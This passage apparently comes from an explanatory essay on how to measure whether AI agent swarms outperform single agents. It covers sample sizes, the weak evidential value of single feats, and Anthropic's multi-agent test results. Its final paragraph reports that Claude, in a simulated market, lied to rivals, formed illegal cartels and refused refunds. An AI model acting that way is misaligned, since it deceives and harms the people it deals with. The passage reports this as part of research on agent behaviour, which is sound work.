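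Fewer tasks are enough if both systems attempt the same ones. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to separate them, so what matters is the share, s, on which exactly one succeeds:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s / d².

In Tran and Kiela's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, exactly one of the two systems was right on 196 of 1,175 questions, or 17 percent. At that rate, a researcher needs about 1,450 tasks to detect a difference of 3 percentage points.

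Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate a margin of error of 3.0 points for a score on 1,017 tasks and 9.8 points for a score on 100. They used 100 tasks per test set for two of their three models, enough to detect a collapse in scores but not a modest gain.

Trying many designs creates a different problem, because the best of twenty teams will often look good by luck even if none has a real advantage. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 team designs, none of which offered a real gain. An analysis that did not account for the search produced a false claim of success 24.6 percent of the time, and a stricter procedure reduced this to 2.0 percent. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing the design on one set of tasks and measuring it on another.

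### Why a single feat is weak evidence

Nobody can afford to run 10,000 agents on 1,450 problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, so people argue from individual feats. But a feat helps decide between the two views only if it is much more likely under one than under the other.

Suppose OpenAI's swarm had a 50 percent chance of finding the proof if the more-of-the-same view is right, because it had a strong new model and 130 billion tokens to use. Suppose it had a 60 percent chance if the difference-in-kind view is right. Someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now put the second at about 55 percent, so even a great achievement like this proof is only weak evidence for a difference in kind. Companies are also more likely to announce successes than failures, which weakens the evidence further.

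Even many successes by swarms can't prove that the task needs a swarm. A single success by a lone instance would be much more informative, because it would refute that claim. After a swarm solves a problem, the most useful experiment is therefore to give the same problem to smaller groups, down to one instance with the full token budget. These trials would also supply some of the data that Naam wants on how much extra agents help.

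Once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training, so the test requires someone to preserve the old weights and a copy of the internet from before the announcement. The test would also be slow, since a single instance with the whole Navier–Stokes budget would need about a century.

### What developers measure now

Some developers have begun to publish tests of groups of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares single agents with two kinds of team. In the first, five or ten equal agents all see the full task and can message each other, and one acts as lead. In the second, a lead agent starts as many subagents as it likes, and they see only what it tells them.

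On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts on the web, the team of ten answered 93.6 percent of questions correctly, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. It was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. A team of five was 5.6 times as fast, so adding five more agents saved little time.

The test probably has about 1,250 questions, since Anthropic's correction to its earlier Opus 4.6 results lowered the score by 0.24 points for three fewer right answers. With that many questions and scores this high, chance alone is unlikely to explain a 3.1-point gap. The gap was similar for Opus 4.6 (86.6 versus 83.7 percent).

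The same correction shows how easily a comparison can become uneven. After finding that some answers came from unintended shortcuts, Anthropic marked three of the single agent's answers wrong without letting it try again. But it let the team retry eleven questions with the leaks removed, and the team got eight right. The effect on the scores was small, but both systems should have had the same chance to retry.

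In the second test for Opus 5, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. On 166 tasks, a team of five reached an average score of 60 percent in less than half the time a single agent took. Each agent had a limit of 1 million tokens, so the team could use five times as many as the single agent. Anthropic attributes the team's faster progress to working in parallel and using more tokens, which is what the more-of-the-same view predicts.

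On BrowseComp, ten agents limited to 1 million tokens each had the same combined limit as the single agent with the highest limit, but they may not have used the same number of tokens. Anthropic reports that teams reached a given score faster but at a higher cost. It estimated the times by calculating how long each agent's own tokens and tool use would take and reporting the longest. If that leaves out time spent waiting for a teammate's message, a real team would be slower than the estimate.

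These tests include the bottom and top of the ladder, but not ten independent agents whose answers are put to a vote or read by one more agent. They also don't include a silent team, which Anthropic could create by removing the two tools for sending messages and waiting for them. So the tests show that the teams were faster and somewhat more accurate, but not that communication was the reason.

Anthropic appears to want better measurements. One example project in its job listing *Research Engineer, Agents* is a new evaluation that "measures how many agents interact in groups to solve problems". The listing doesn't specify what such an evaluation should hold constant.

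Tests of what groups tend to do are rarer than tests of what they can do. Will Anderson argues that testing one agent might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour as testing a swarm, but can't show how the whole swarm would develop. In Vending Bench Arena, the simulated market in which agents run competing businesses, Claude lied to rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.
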